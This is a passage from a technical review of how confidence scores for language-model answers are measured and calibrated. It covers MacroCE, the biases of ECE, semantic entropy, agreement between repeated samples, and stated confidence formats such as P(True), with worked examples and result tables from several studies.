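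### MacroCE and the consistency method

Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, ran into the same problem in open-domain question answering. Their system retrieved ten Wikipedia passages per question, and its reader picked the ten best answer spans from each. A softmax over these 100 candidates supplied the confidence score. They chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on a development set, because the list could contain several correct spans or none. On Natural Questions, the system answered 35.2% of the questions correctly, with these results:

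| Confidence scores | ECE | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 30.4% | 44.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.7% | 42.5% |
| Development-set accuracy for every answer | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Consistency method | 33.1% | 31.7% |

Giving every answer the same score produced the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). Temperature scaling also moved the scores closer together. On HotpotQA, which the system had not trained on, it compressed every score into the range from 0.1 to 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed together.

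Si and colleagues proposed MacroCE, short for macro-average calibration error, as a replacement for ECE. It averages the error over right answers and over wrong answers separately, then takes the mean of the two:

MacroCE = ½ × (average of 1 − f over right answers + average of f over wrong answers)

Scorer A gets ½ × (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5, as any constant score would. Scorer B gets ½ × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.2.

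Their consistency method compares versions of the reader saved at five points during training. The final version supplies the answer, and the confidence score is 1 if enough of the saved versions gave the same answer and 0 otherwise. When asked who sang "You'll Be A Woman Soon" in *Pulp Fiction*, the reader correctly answered "Urge Overkill" earlier in training, but its final answer was "Neil Diamond", who recorded the original. Its uncorrected confidence in the wrong answer was 0.93, compared with 0.58 after temperature scaling and 0 with the consistency method.

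The method reduced MacroCE to 31.7%. Five separately trained readers, with the majority vote as the final answer, did almost as well at 32.2%, so most of the benefit seems to come from comparing several models of any kind. Users of commercial models can't apply the method because they don't have access to training checkpoints.

### The human study

Si and colleagues also tested whether the scores helped people. They showed twenty annotators the same 100 questions with the system's answers, 35% of which were right, and asked them to judge whether each answer was correct. Five saw no confidence scores, five saw the uncorrected scores, five saw the temperature-scaled scores, and five saw the scores from the consistency method.

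The researchers summarised the judgments with F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that people accepted. F1 was 0.46 without scores, 0.48 with uncorrected scores, 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.58 with the consistency method. Always following the consistency method would have given 0.64, so people did worse when they overruled it.

MacroCE ranks the three kinds of score in the same order as the human results, while ECE ranks the consistency method last. This is weak support for MacroCE, partly because the sizes of the improvements don't match. Temperature scaling improved F1 by 0.06 and lowered MacroCE by only 2 percentage points, while the consistency method improved F1 by another 0.04 and lowered MacroCE by almost 11 points. With five people per group, a difference of 0.04 could also be chance. F1 is also a doubtful measure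 here, because someone who accepted every answer without reading it would get 0.52, more than the people who saw no scores or uncorrected ones.

### What is wrong with MacroCE

The formula for MacroCE can be rearranged:

MacroCE = ½ × (1 − (average score of right answers − average score of wrong answers))

MacroCE depends only on the gap between the two averages. If scorer B gave 0.6 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, its MacroCE would still be 0.2. MacroCE therefore measures discrimination, although its name refers to calibration.

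This also explains why MacroCE barely changes with the share of right answers, which Si and colleagues count as an advantage. When they resampled their data so that 10%, 50% or 90% of the answers were right, the ECE of the uncorrected scores fell from 70% to 34% to 8%, while MacroCE stayed between 44% and 46%. But this resampling does change calibration, because a score of 0.8 is badly wrong if few of the answers that get it are right. A measure of calibration ought to reflect that change.

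MacroCE is also linear in each score, so it pushes scores to the extremes. For an answer with a probability p of being right, in a large dataset with accuracy a, raising the score reduces the expected MacroCE whenever

p / a > (1 − p) / (1 − a)

which is the same as p > a. The best score is then 1, and for any answer with p below a it is 0. If accuracy is 35%, an answer with a 40% chance of being right should get a score of 1, although it is more likely wrong than right.

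Averaging the absolute errors over all answers together doesn't solve this. Brehmer and Gneiting show that the best score under mean absolute error is 1 when p is at least one half and 0 otherwise. The three kinds of measure therefore call for very different scores for the same answer:

| Measure | Best score for an answer with a 40% chance of being right, at 35% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brier score or log loss | 0.4 |
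| Mean absolute error | 0 |
| MacroCE | 1 |

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, half with a 40% chance of being right and half with a 30% chance. If it reports exactly these probabilities, its expected ECE is close to 0, its Brier score is about 0.225 and its MacroCE is about 0.49. If it instead reports 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, its MacroCE improves to about 0.45, but its Brier score doubles to 0.45 and it gives 300 wrong answers a confidence of 1.

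The paper's own results show the same effect. One of its baselines gives a score of 1 to the most confident 35% or so of answers and 0 to the rest. The main results list a MacroCE of 53.2% for this baseline, but the appendix gives errors of 53.2% on right answers and 29.8% on wrong ones, which average to 41.5%. At 41.5%, rounding the uncorrected scores this way slightly beat temperature scaling. When the system took its answer from the top passage only, rounding cut MacroCE from 44.8% to 36.4%.

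The consistency method provides useful information even without rounding, reaching about 35.5% with the share of agreeing versions as the score. Si and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need middling scores to express uncertainty. Lacking them is a serious limitation when showing probabilities to users, since many answers have a middling chance of being right.

### Bins, small samples and confidence intervals

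ECE is usually too high on small samples, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. In a bin of 20 answers that each have a 50% chance of being right, the number of right answers usually differs from 10, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. For n answers that each have probability p of being right, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n), or 0.09 in this case.

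A perfectly calibrated system has an expected ECE of about 0.07 on 200 answers and 0.02 on 2,000, assuming scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Meyer and colleagues report an ECE of 0.029 on 99 questions, which could easily come from perfectly calibrated scores.

Adding bins makes this worse because each one holds fewer answers, but using fewer bins leaves more room for opposite errors to cancel out. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulated data with a known calibration error to look for the best compromise. The best number of bins grew with the sample size, and bins holding equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width. They recommend increasing the number of bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next.

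The way ECE is computed can change which correction method appears to work best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three correction methods on each of ten image classifiers. The method with the lowest standard ECE was also the best by their closest estimate of the true error for three of the classifiers, and using their own version of ECE raised this to seven. The kind of bin made little difference for Si and colleagues, whose temperature-scaled system had an ECE of 4.0% with equal-width bins and 4.3% with bins holding equal numbers of predictions. The gaps between the methods they compared were so large that such differences hardly mattered.

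Evaluators can estimate the uncertainty in a calibration measure with a bootstrap. They draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set, then recalculate the measure. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

Some evaluators sample several responses per question, as *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* does with eight responses on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Responses to the same question are not independent, because a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole questions and keep each question's responses together, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) does. Treating 200 questions with eight responses each as 1,600 separate tests could make the confidence interval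 far too narrow.

A bootstrap does not remove the upward bias in ECE, since every resample is as small as the original sample. To test for miscalibration, an evaluator can keep the scores, draw random grades as if each score were the true probability, and calculate ECE from these, repeating this many times to find the range of ECE that a perfectly calibrated system would produce by chance. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, provided that the number of bins grows with the sample size within certain limits.

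The Brier score avoids most of these difficulties. It needs no bins, and its average over a small sample is not systematically too high or too low.

### Calibration within groups of questions

A system can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for individual users. Suppose it answers 200 questions about geography and 200 about politics, and gives every answer a score of 0.8. It gets 130 of the geography answers right (65%) and 190 of the politics answers (95%). Overall, 320 of 400 are right, or 80%, so ECE is 0. But the scores are 15 points too high for someone who asks only about geography and 15 points too low for someone who asks only about politics.

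Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, therefore require calibration within each group of question-answer pairs:

P(correct | score = p, group = g) = p, for every score p and every group g

The matching error measure averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over all combinations of score and group, weighted by the number of answers in each. In the example it is 0.15, although ordinary ECE is 0. A constant score also has an error above 0 whenever accuracy differs between the groups.

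Their experiments suggest that corrections based on averages leave large group-wise errors. They tested Mistral, an open-weight language model, on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. The group-wise error of its stated confidence was 0.639. Platt scaling fitted to all the questions together reduced this to 0.258, and one of their own methods, which adjusts the correction for each group, reduced it to 0.149.

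The result depends on how the evaluator forms the groups. Manggala and colleagues turned each question-answer pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then repeatedly split the pairs into groups with similar meanings. This works without topic labels, but the groups have no names and may not match what any user cares about. An evaluator who knows the users' interests could instead define groups by subject, date or language.

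Smaller groups also bring back the sampling problem. Dividing 2,000 answers into ten groups with ten bins each leaves 20 answers per bin, the same as dividing 200 answers into ten bins. The expected error for perfectly calibrated scores is then about 0.07 again, so evaluators can realistically check a handful of large groups but not hundreds of small ones.

### Which measures to report

If users will see the score as a probability, calibration matters most. The evaluator should show a reliability diagram with the number of answers in each bin and report ECE or smooth ECE, overall and for the main groups of questions. The evaluator should also report AUROC, because it makes a constant score immediately apparent. *CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together for this reason.

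If the score only decides whether to show or withhold an answer, its absolute level doesn't matter, since the developer can move the threshold. The risk-coverage curve is then the most informative measure, and the risk at the coverage the developer plans to use is more relevant than AURC. AUROC alone can mislead when systems differ in accuracy. A system with an accuracy of 95% and an AUROC of 0.7 will usually make fewer mistakes at a given coverage than one with an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.8.

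The Brier score is the best single measure for comparing two scoring methods on the same answers. The evaluator should bootstrap the difference between the methods, using the same resampled questions for both, so that hard questions affect both equally. Comparisons between models should also report accuracy and the version of the Brier score that corrects for it.

Every table of results should include a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence score, equal to the accuracy on a separate set of questions. This baseline is easy to calculate. If a method does not have a lower Brier score than the baseline, its scores have not yet been shown to be useful for individual answers.

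## Confidence from token probabilities and repeated samples

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so the easiest confidence score to obtain is the probability of its answer. It needs no extra prompts or labelled data, but it depends heavily on how the answer is worded. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by asking the model the same question several times and checking how often its answers agree.

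### Sequence probability and length normalisation

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give an answer probability of about 0.35.

For answers that include reasoning, the product of token probabilities becomes useless as a confidence score. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected answers to maths and science questions, with average answer lengths of 286 to 2,403 tokens depending on the dataset. Even if every token had a probability of 0.99, a 286-token answer would score 0.06 and a 2,403-token answer practically zero. Müller and colleagues also tested a refined score that accounts for whether each token's likely alternatives would change the meaning. This score still multiplies over all the tokens, and it fell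 towards zero for right and wrong answers alike.

Length normalisation replaces the product with the geometric mean, (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N), where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities of the answer's N tokens. An answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 then scores 0.9, whether it has ten tokens or a hundred. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this treats long answers as no less certain than short ones. That is sometimes reasonable, but on TriviaQA, where the expected answer is usually a few words, a long answer may well indicate uncertainty.

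The geometric mean also gives every token the same weight. Suppose a ten-token sentence names Michio Sugeno, and the one token that determines the name has a probability of 0.3 while the other nine have 0.99. The sequence probability is 0.27, close to the model's chance of generating that name, but the geometric mean is 0.88, which is not the probability of any particular event.

Both scores can understate a model's confidence when the same answer can be worded in several ways. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The model gives Paris a total probability of 0.9, but its most likely string scores only 0.5, and length normalisation doesn't change that score if "Paris" is a single token. If "Rome" replaced "It's Paris", the most likely string would still score 0.5, although the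 model would then be split between two cities. The probability of a single string therefore doesn't distinguish uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about its wording.

### Sampling answers and merging them

Repeated sampling can instead give a confidence score for an answer's meaning. The developer samples several answers randomly, so that they can vary, and groups those that mean the same thing.

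Kuhn and colleagues merge two answers if each follows from the other according to an entailment model. They first attach the question to both answers, because "Paris" alone isn't a statement that can entail anything. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but checking each new answer against one member of each existing group takes far fewer comparisons. The researchers labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the entailment model's decisions were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. Later studies often use a prompted language model instead.

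Suppose a model answers the Rosenblatt question ten times. Six answers name Sugeno, three name Geoffrey Hinton and one names John Hopfield. The largest class has a share of 6/10, so the answer is Sugeno with a confidence of 0.6. The other common score is the entropy of the classes, known as semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 if all ten answers agree and ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if they all differ.

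Entropy depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the four answers that didn't name Sugeno had named four different people, the largest share would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to 1.23. However, entropy describes the question and not any particular answer, so Sugeno and Hinton get the same value. A developer can use entropy to rank questions from most to least certain, but it isn't a probability, so the developer has to convert it with labelled data before comparing it with accuracy, whereas the share of the largest class is already on the same scale as accuracy.

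Published entropies aren't always comparable, because they can be calculated with different formulas. When token probabilities are available, Kuhn and colleagues add up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each class. Their printed formula takes an unweighted average of −ln p over the classes. For class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives 1.34, whereas weighting each class by its probability gives 0.90.

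The number of samples limits how precise the score can be. With ten samples, the share can only be a multiple of 0.1, and a share of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.15. A low sampling temperature raises agreement because the model repeats its most likely answer more often, but it doesn't make that answer more likely to be right.

### Early results with semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 and tested it on language models from the OPT family, including one with 30 billion parameters. It was better than entropy over strings at predicting which TriviaQA and CoQA answers were right, and its advantage grew with model size. Fewer than 20 samples were often enough.

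In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested six open-weight models on five datasets, sampling ten answers per question. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. A version of semantic entropy that counts answers instead of using token probabilities did about as well as the full version.

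Some of the remaining errors came from the merging step. When the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The program put them in separate classes and so flagged the model as uncertain, although the answers were compatible.

These results established that agreement in meaning is a better signal than agreement in wording. They concern discrimination, though, not calibration.

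### Why a base model can be calibrated over meanings

Models are trained to predict the next token, with no explicit objective for meaning, so it isn't obvious why the share of a semantic class should match accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for base models, which have had next-token training but no further training to follow instructions.

Their argument starts from the training loss, the average of −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Suppose a model puts a probability of 0.7 on its top semantic class for a certain group of questions, but that class is right only 60% of the time. Now multiply the probability of every string in the top class by 0.64 and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The top class drops from 0.7 to 0.6. The part of the loss that depends on the choice between the top class and everything else was

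−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

and is now

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673.

The rest of the loss doesn't change, because the strings within the top class keep their relative probabilities, and so do the strings outside it. A miscalibrated model could therefore lower its loss with a simple adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated.

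The next step is to assume that training has already found every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Related work has proved only weaker versions of this claim.

It remains to ask when the adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it has to start with the first token. The adjusted probability of each possible next token is proportional to

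old probability × [1 + (k − 1) × g]

where k is the multiplier (0.64 in the example) and g is the probability that the finished answer will land in the top class if that token comes next. For the capital of France, g should be easy to predict from the question. For a long calculation, the model may have no way of predicting its final answer until it has done the work. The adjustment is then hard to learn, and training can leave the miscalibration in place.

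To meet this condition, a model only has to predict its own answers, not whether they are correct. This may explain how a weak model can still be well calibrated.

The theory implies that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. It does not imply this for models that reason before answering, or for models trained further with a different objective, such as maximising a reward.

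### What instruction tuning and reasoning change

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from families including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. They sampled 50 answers to each question from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two maths datasets, and measured calibration using smooth ECE with a fixed width of 0.05. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a full sentence, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

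The errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mostly of competition-level maths problems, show how much the setting matters:

| Model and answer style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, reasoning first | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
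| Instruction-tuned, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, reasoning first | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

Reasoning raised the base models' calibration errors to 0.20 or more. Across the study, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its lead over other answers was often small. If 60% of the samples gave the right answer on every question, accuracy would be 100% but confidence only 60%.

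The pattern is reversed among the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, where reasoning gave the lowest errors, so reasoning does not always harm calibration. The errors of about 0.94 are only possible if nearly every answer was wrong and nearly every one had very high confidence. This may partly reflect problems with the short-answer format or with extracting the answers.

The clearest evidence on how training affects calibration comes from three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version fine-tuned on example conversations with the same next-token loss. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation, was much worse. That method trains a model to favour the responses that people preferred. The theory would lead us to expect this result, since only the last step replaces the next-token loss, but the evidence covers a single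 family of models.

The researchers also tested whether calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answers. They trained small add-on modules for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's distribution of final answers on GSM8K directly from the question. Where the module predicted this distribution well, the original model was usually well calibrated. The modules predicted poorly in the settings with reasoning, and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. These were also the settings with high calibration error.

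The tests of reasoning covered only maths, so it's unclear how much reasoning affects calibration on factual questions. The results on instruction tuning matter more to most users because the chat models they use have all had further training.

Instruction tuning also affects token probabilities directly. Müller and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, so paraphrase can't affect the probabilities. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Among models trained to reason, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread their probabilities more and were often better calibrated. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not published enough detail to check.

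### Agreement in long scientific answers

Müller and colleagues then tested four confidence scores on 685,000 long answers from twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The questions came from seven science and maths datasets, ranging from school arithmetic to graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. They generated each answer once and applied all four methods to it, so differences in the answers could not explain differences between the methods.

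Only agreement between repeated answers gave well-calibrated scores. The true-or-false prompt mostly produced values close to 1, and the models' written confidence was also mostly high, whether or not the answer was right. Measuring agreement required ten answers per question, so it took far more computation than scoring a single answer.

This seems to conflict with the finding that instruction tuning and reasoning can break calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found poor calibration on maths problems with reasoning. Müller and colleagues nevertheless describe that work as limited to short answers, and present their own result as an extension of it.

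Differences in the task may explain part of this. For the multiple-choice datasets, which supplied most of the answers, the models judged whether each option was correct separately, rather than choosing among the options. The samples therefore fell into only two classes, and the majority share could never be below 0.5. With one correct option in four, a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time. An open question has many more possible wrong answers. The arithmetic datasets are closer to open questions, but equivalent numbers are much easier to merge than equivalent names and descriptions.

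The studies also used different measures of calibration. The main comparison by Müller and colleagues uses the correlation between each bin's confidence and its accuracy. That correlation can be perfect even if every score is 20 points too high, although their reliability diagrams would show the gap. The benchmark is good evidence that agreement is more informative than the alternatives for long answers, but weaker evidence that an agreement share of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right on an open question.

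### Why the winning share is too high

Even with perfect merging, the share of the largest class is biased upward, because the developer uses the same samples to pick the class and to estimate its probability. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. Ten samples split 5–5 only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise one answer is ahead by chance, and the developer reports the larger share. The reported share averages 0.62, although each answer's true probability is 0.5. With 50 samples the average is still 0.56.

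Wang and colleagues correct for this in Sem-ECE, a method for measuring calibration from repeated answers. They split the samples into two blocks, choose the most common answer in the first, and use its share of the second block as the confidence score. With two equally likely answers, the score averages exactly 0.5.

When one answer is only slightly more likely than another, the held-out share instead underestimates the likelier answer's probability on average, because the first block sometimes picks the less likely answer. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. If all ten samples are used both to choose an answer and to score it, the winning share averages 0.65. If five are used to choose and the other five to score, the chosen answer's share averages 0.54. This is a fair estimate of how often the model gives the chosen answer, but it is below the likelier answer's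 probability of 0.6.

Both biases shrink as the number of samples grows, and they nearly vanish when one answer is far ahead. Wang and colleagues prove that the held-out version gives a lower ECE on close questions where the model is overconfident, but the lower figure is not always more accurate. With 50 samples, it is closer to the ECE that unlimited samples would give only if the top two answers are within about 9 percentage points of each other. For somewhat larger gaps, the held-out version gives a lower ECE because it underestimates confidence, which lowers the ECE of any overconfident model.

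### Results on fifteen model-benchmark pairs

Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models on SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam and PopQA, which asks about relatively obscure people and things. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 without reasoning, and Mistral Large. Each answered every question 50 times, and GPT-5.4 merged the answers. The table compares the ECE of confidence that the models stated in percent, of the ordinary winning share, and of the held-out share:

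| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Winning share | Held-out share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT | 0.336 | 0.515 | 0.198 | **0.179** |
| SimpleQA | Claude | 0.482 | **0.203** | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| SimpleQA | Gemini | 0.609 | 0.377 | 0.181 | **0.172** |
| SimpleQA | Grok | 0.229 | 0.606 | 0.365 | **0.349** |
| SimpleQA | Mistral | 0.260 | 0.602 | 0.522 | **0.512** |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT | 0.101 | 0.680 | 0.470 | **0.452** |
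| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude | 0.205 | 0.456 | 0.457 | **0.440** |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini | 0.151 | 0.792 | 0.536 | **0.523** |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Grok | 0.069 | 0.732 | 0.598 | **0.584** |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Mistral | 0.053 | 0.814 | 0.687 | **0.675** |
| PopQA | GPT | 0.399 | 0.376 | 0.272 | **0.261** |
| PopQA | Claude | 0.505 | **0.277** | 0.397 | 0.389 |
| PopQA | Gemini | 0.508 | 0.459 | 0.313 | **0.307** |
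| PopQA | Grok | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.313 | **0.302** |
| PopQA | Mistral | 0.389 | **0.472** | 0.480 | 0.474 |

The held-out share had the lowest error on 12 of the 15 pairs. Stated confidence had the lowest error on the other three, by a clear margin for Claude on SimpleQA and PopQA but by only 0.001 for Mistral on PopQA. The comparison was slightly unfair to stated confidence, because the researchers counted a response as 100% confident if they couldn't find a percentage in it.

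The held-out correction lowered ECE on every pair, but by no more than 0.02, and ECE on SimpleQA remained between 0.17 and 0.51. The upward bias was a minor problem with 50 samples per question, but it would matter more with only five or ten.

These errors are far larger than those of the base models in the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the gap can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone, but it is in the direction that Nakkiran and colleagues' theory would suggest. Agreement between samples was usually the better of the two scores here, but it was still too inaccurate to show to users as a probability.

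### When a model repeats the same mistake

Most of the remaining calibration error comes from models that repeat the same wrong answer across samples. On SimpleQA, Claude's most common answer made up an average share of 0.835 of its samples, while its accuracy was 0.482. The difference, 0.353, equals its expected calibration error (ECE) to three decimal places.

More samples can't fix this. If a model always repeats a common misconception, they only make its score of 1.0 more precise.

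Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Repeated sampling exposes this kind of error. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't expose errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong or its reasoning fails in the same way each time.

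Farquhar et al. argued that confabulations made up a large part of models' errors at the time, because semantic entropy beat a classifier trained on internal activations, which can in principle detect consistent errors as well. Results on SimpleQA suggest that consistent errors are a bigger problem than this implied. But SimpleQA includes only questions that a model had answered incorrectly, so it may contain more of these errors than everyday questions do.

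Asking several different models could expose some of these mistakes, as long as the models have not all learned them from the same sources.

### When a question has several right answers

When a question has more than one right answer, agreement between samples makes confidence too low rather than too high. Suppose someone asks for an over-the-counter headache drug, and a model answers 20 times. It answers acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times, and gives a wrong answer twice. The model is right 90% of the time, but its confidence is 0.3 for acetaminophen and 0.6 for ibuprofen.

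The example comes from *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* by Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Sem-ECE team. They built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. Most of the facts come from Wikidata, and ten experts checked them. The questions follow templates, such as "Name one person who received" a given award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds right answers without otherwise changing the question.

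For Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy and agreement moved in opposite directions:

| Right answers per question | Accuracy | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% |

The model was about 3 points overconfident on questions with one right answer and about 26 points underconfident on questions with six right answers. Agreement dropped nearly three times as much as it did for the 8-billion-parameter version. The researchers attribute this to a larger model having learned more of the right answers and so alternating among more of them.

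This also harms discrimination when different kinds of question are mixed, because a share of 0.4 might mean that the model is guessing or that it has several good answers to choose from. The AUROC of agreement fell from 0.802 on questions with one right answer to 0.753 on all four kinds together.

As a remedy, the team adds up the token-based probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of taking only the largest class. If a model gives "acetaminophen" a probability of 0.3 and "ibuprofen" 0.5, and both are sampled, the score is 0.8. This assumes that each distinct string counts once, since otherwise the total could exceed 1. A model that is guessing tends to spread its probability over many unlikely strings, so the few that are sampled have a low total. The method doesn't need to merge answers by meaning, because every string goes into the same total.

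On the full mixture, this raised AUROC to 0.767, 1.4 points above agreement. On questions with one right answer, the two methods were about equal. The gain is small, and limits are to be expected because a high sum shows that the model has narrowed the question down to a few answers, not that those answers are correct. For example, a model that gives Sugeno 0.5 and Hinton 0.4 gets a score of 0.9 whether or not both are right.

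The method also depends on token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Sample counts can't replace them, because the shares of all the classes always add up to 1. The researchers tried counting only classes with a share above 0.25, but this had an AUROC of 0.730 on the mixture, worse than plain agreement. The method would probably also work less well on longer answers, since a model can phrase a sentence in many ways and most of those wordings would never appear among the samples.

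The main evaluation uses AUROC, so it doesn't show whether a total of 0.8 corresponds to 80% accuracy. Asking the model whether a single answer is right avoids the competition between right answers more directly. Llama's average score from the true-or-false prompt fell only from 79.2% on questions with one right answer to 75.4% on questions with six. But accuracy rose by almost 14 points over the same range, so this score didn't track accuracy either, and the score was too high throughout.

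## Confidence the model states about its own answer

A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. This works with any commercial service, because it doesn't require token probabilities, and it takes far less computation than sampling ten or fifty answers. But the stated confidence is also generated text, and a model can write "95%" next to a wrong answer as easily as next to a right one.

### Four ways to ask

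Researchers mostly use four formats, shown here with shortened prompts for the Rosenblatt question:

| Format | Example prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Give your best answer and the chance, in percent, that it is right." | The number the model writes |
| Several guesses | "Give your four best guesses and a probability for each." | The highest probability, with its guess as the answer |
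| P(True) | "Proposed answer: Michio Sugeno. Is this (A) true or (B) false?" | The probability of "true" |
| Words | "Give your best answer and say if it is almost certain, likely, unlikely…" | A number assigned to the phrase |

None of these formats needs a list of all possible answers. For a percentage, the model only has to produce a number for the answer it gave. P(True) has two options, and the word format has a short list of phrases. When the model gives several guesses, it generates the candidates itself, and their probabilities don't have to add up to 1, which leaves room for other answers. Tian and colleagues took this format from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident after they consider alternatives.

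The name P(True) covers several procedures. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, researchers at Anthropic measured the probability the model assigned to the token for "True". Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they asked the model repeatedly and counted the "True" verdicts. Meyer and colleagues had the model report a number in a second call. A result for one procedure may not hold for the others.

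When a model states its confidence in a phrase such as "likely", the phrase has to be converted to a number before its calibration can be scored. Tian and colleagues took one set of values from a survey of 123 people and made another by measuring how often answers with each phrase were right. They tried both on GPT-4's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The ECE was 0.241 with the survey values and 0.082 with the measured values. The measured values had an advantage because they came from graded answers to the same dataset, and so corrected for GPT-4's general overconfidence there.

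Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a larger table of 115 phrases from psychology studies, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. Confidence scores based on the table beat semantic entropy by 5.6 points of AUROC on GPT-4o's answers to science questions, but ranked answers to school maths problems worse than chance. They found that models use words such as "possible" with less uncertainty than people do. Values fitted to the models' own graded answers worked better than those from human ratings.

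### P(True) and P(IK) in base models

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested P(True) on base models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones but clustered around 50%, so they were badly calibrated. Adding twenty worked examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially on tasks with short answers. The model can then compare the answers, so the improved score partly measures how much they agree. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, perhaps because a model is more likely to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

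The same paper introduced P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". It is the probability, estimated before the model answers a question, that the answer will be correct. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and graded them. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones became 20 training examples labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained the model to predict the label from the question alone.

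The table gives AUROC and Brier scores for the largest model. For AUROC, a question counted as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. The broader training set added arithmetic, LAMBADA (filling in a missing word in a story) and Python functions, but not GSM8K.

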